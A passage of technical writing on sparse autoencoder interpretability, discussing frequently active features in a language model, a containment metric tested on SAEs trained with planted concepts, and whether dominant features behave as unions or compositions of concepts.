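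Other frequently active features have an effect that is easy to name from the model's output. In the same layer, one feature fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. An explainer would have to guess this from the text before the next word. The model itself seems to keep some information active on many tokens, so these features are not simply products of bad training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequently active features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, hardly any such features appeared.

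Planted concepts provide better evidence that dominant features can be polysemantic, because no language model has to explain them. Zhang and Wang trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 128 known concepts and measured containment, which is how reliably one concept is present when a feature fires. If that concept is present in a share $r$ of the feature's firings and a share $p$ of all examples, then

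$$\text{containment} = \frac{r-p}{1-p}$$

A feature that fires only within one concept scores 1, even if it misses part of that concept. The three-topic feature would score about 0.6, because 60% of its passages are about time. In the artificial SAEs, dominant features averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, and the others between 0.10 and 0.11. The difference is consistent across 210 SAEs, but the low scores in both groups matter more, because they mean that most features fired on many concepts.

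The team also used the artificial data to distinguish unions from compositions. For each feature, they found the single concept, the pair joined by "or" and the pair joined by "and" that best matched its activation, then measured the correlations on new data. For dominant features, these were 0.45 for the single concept, 0.62 for "or" and 0.14 for "and". For other features, they were 0.27, 0.36 and 0.07. Dominant features therefore look more like unions than compositions in these data, but they also match their best single concept more closely than other features do. Their containment may still be lower because they respond strongly to one or two concepts and weakly to many others, and containment counts weak and strong activations equally.

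When a dominant feature in a real model scores low, researchers could compare its activation with the token's position and the output's entropy, and list the tokens it promotes, before calling it polysemantic. If one of these accounts for the feature, adding more topics to its explanation would be a mistake. Otherwise, they can test whether it is a union of its apparent topics by using sentences that contain only one of them.
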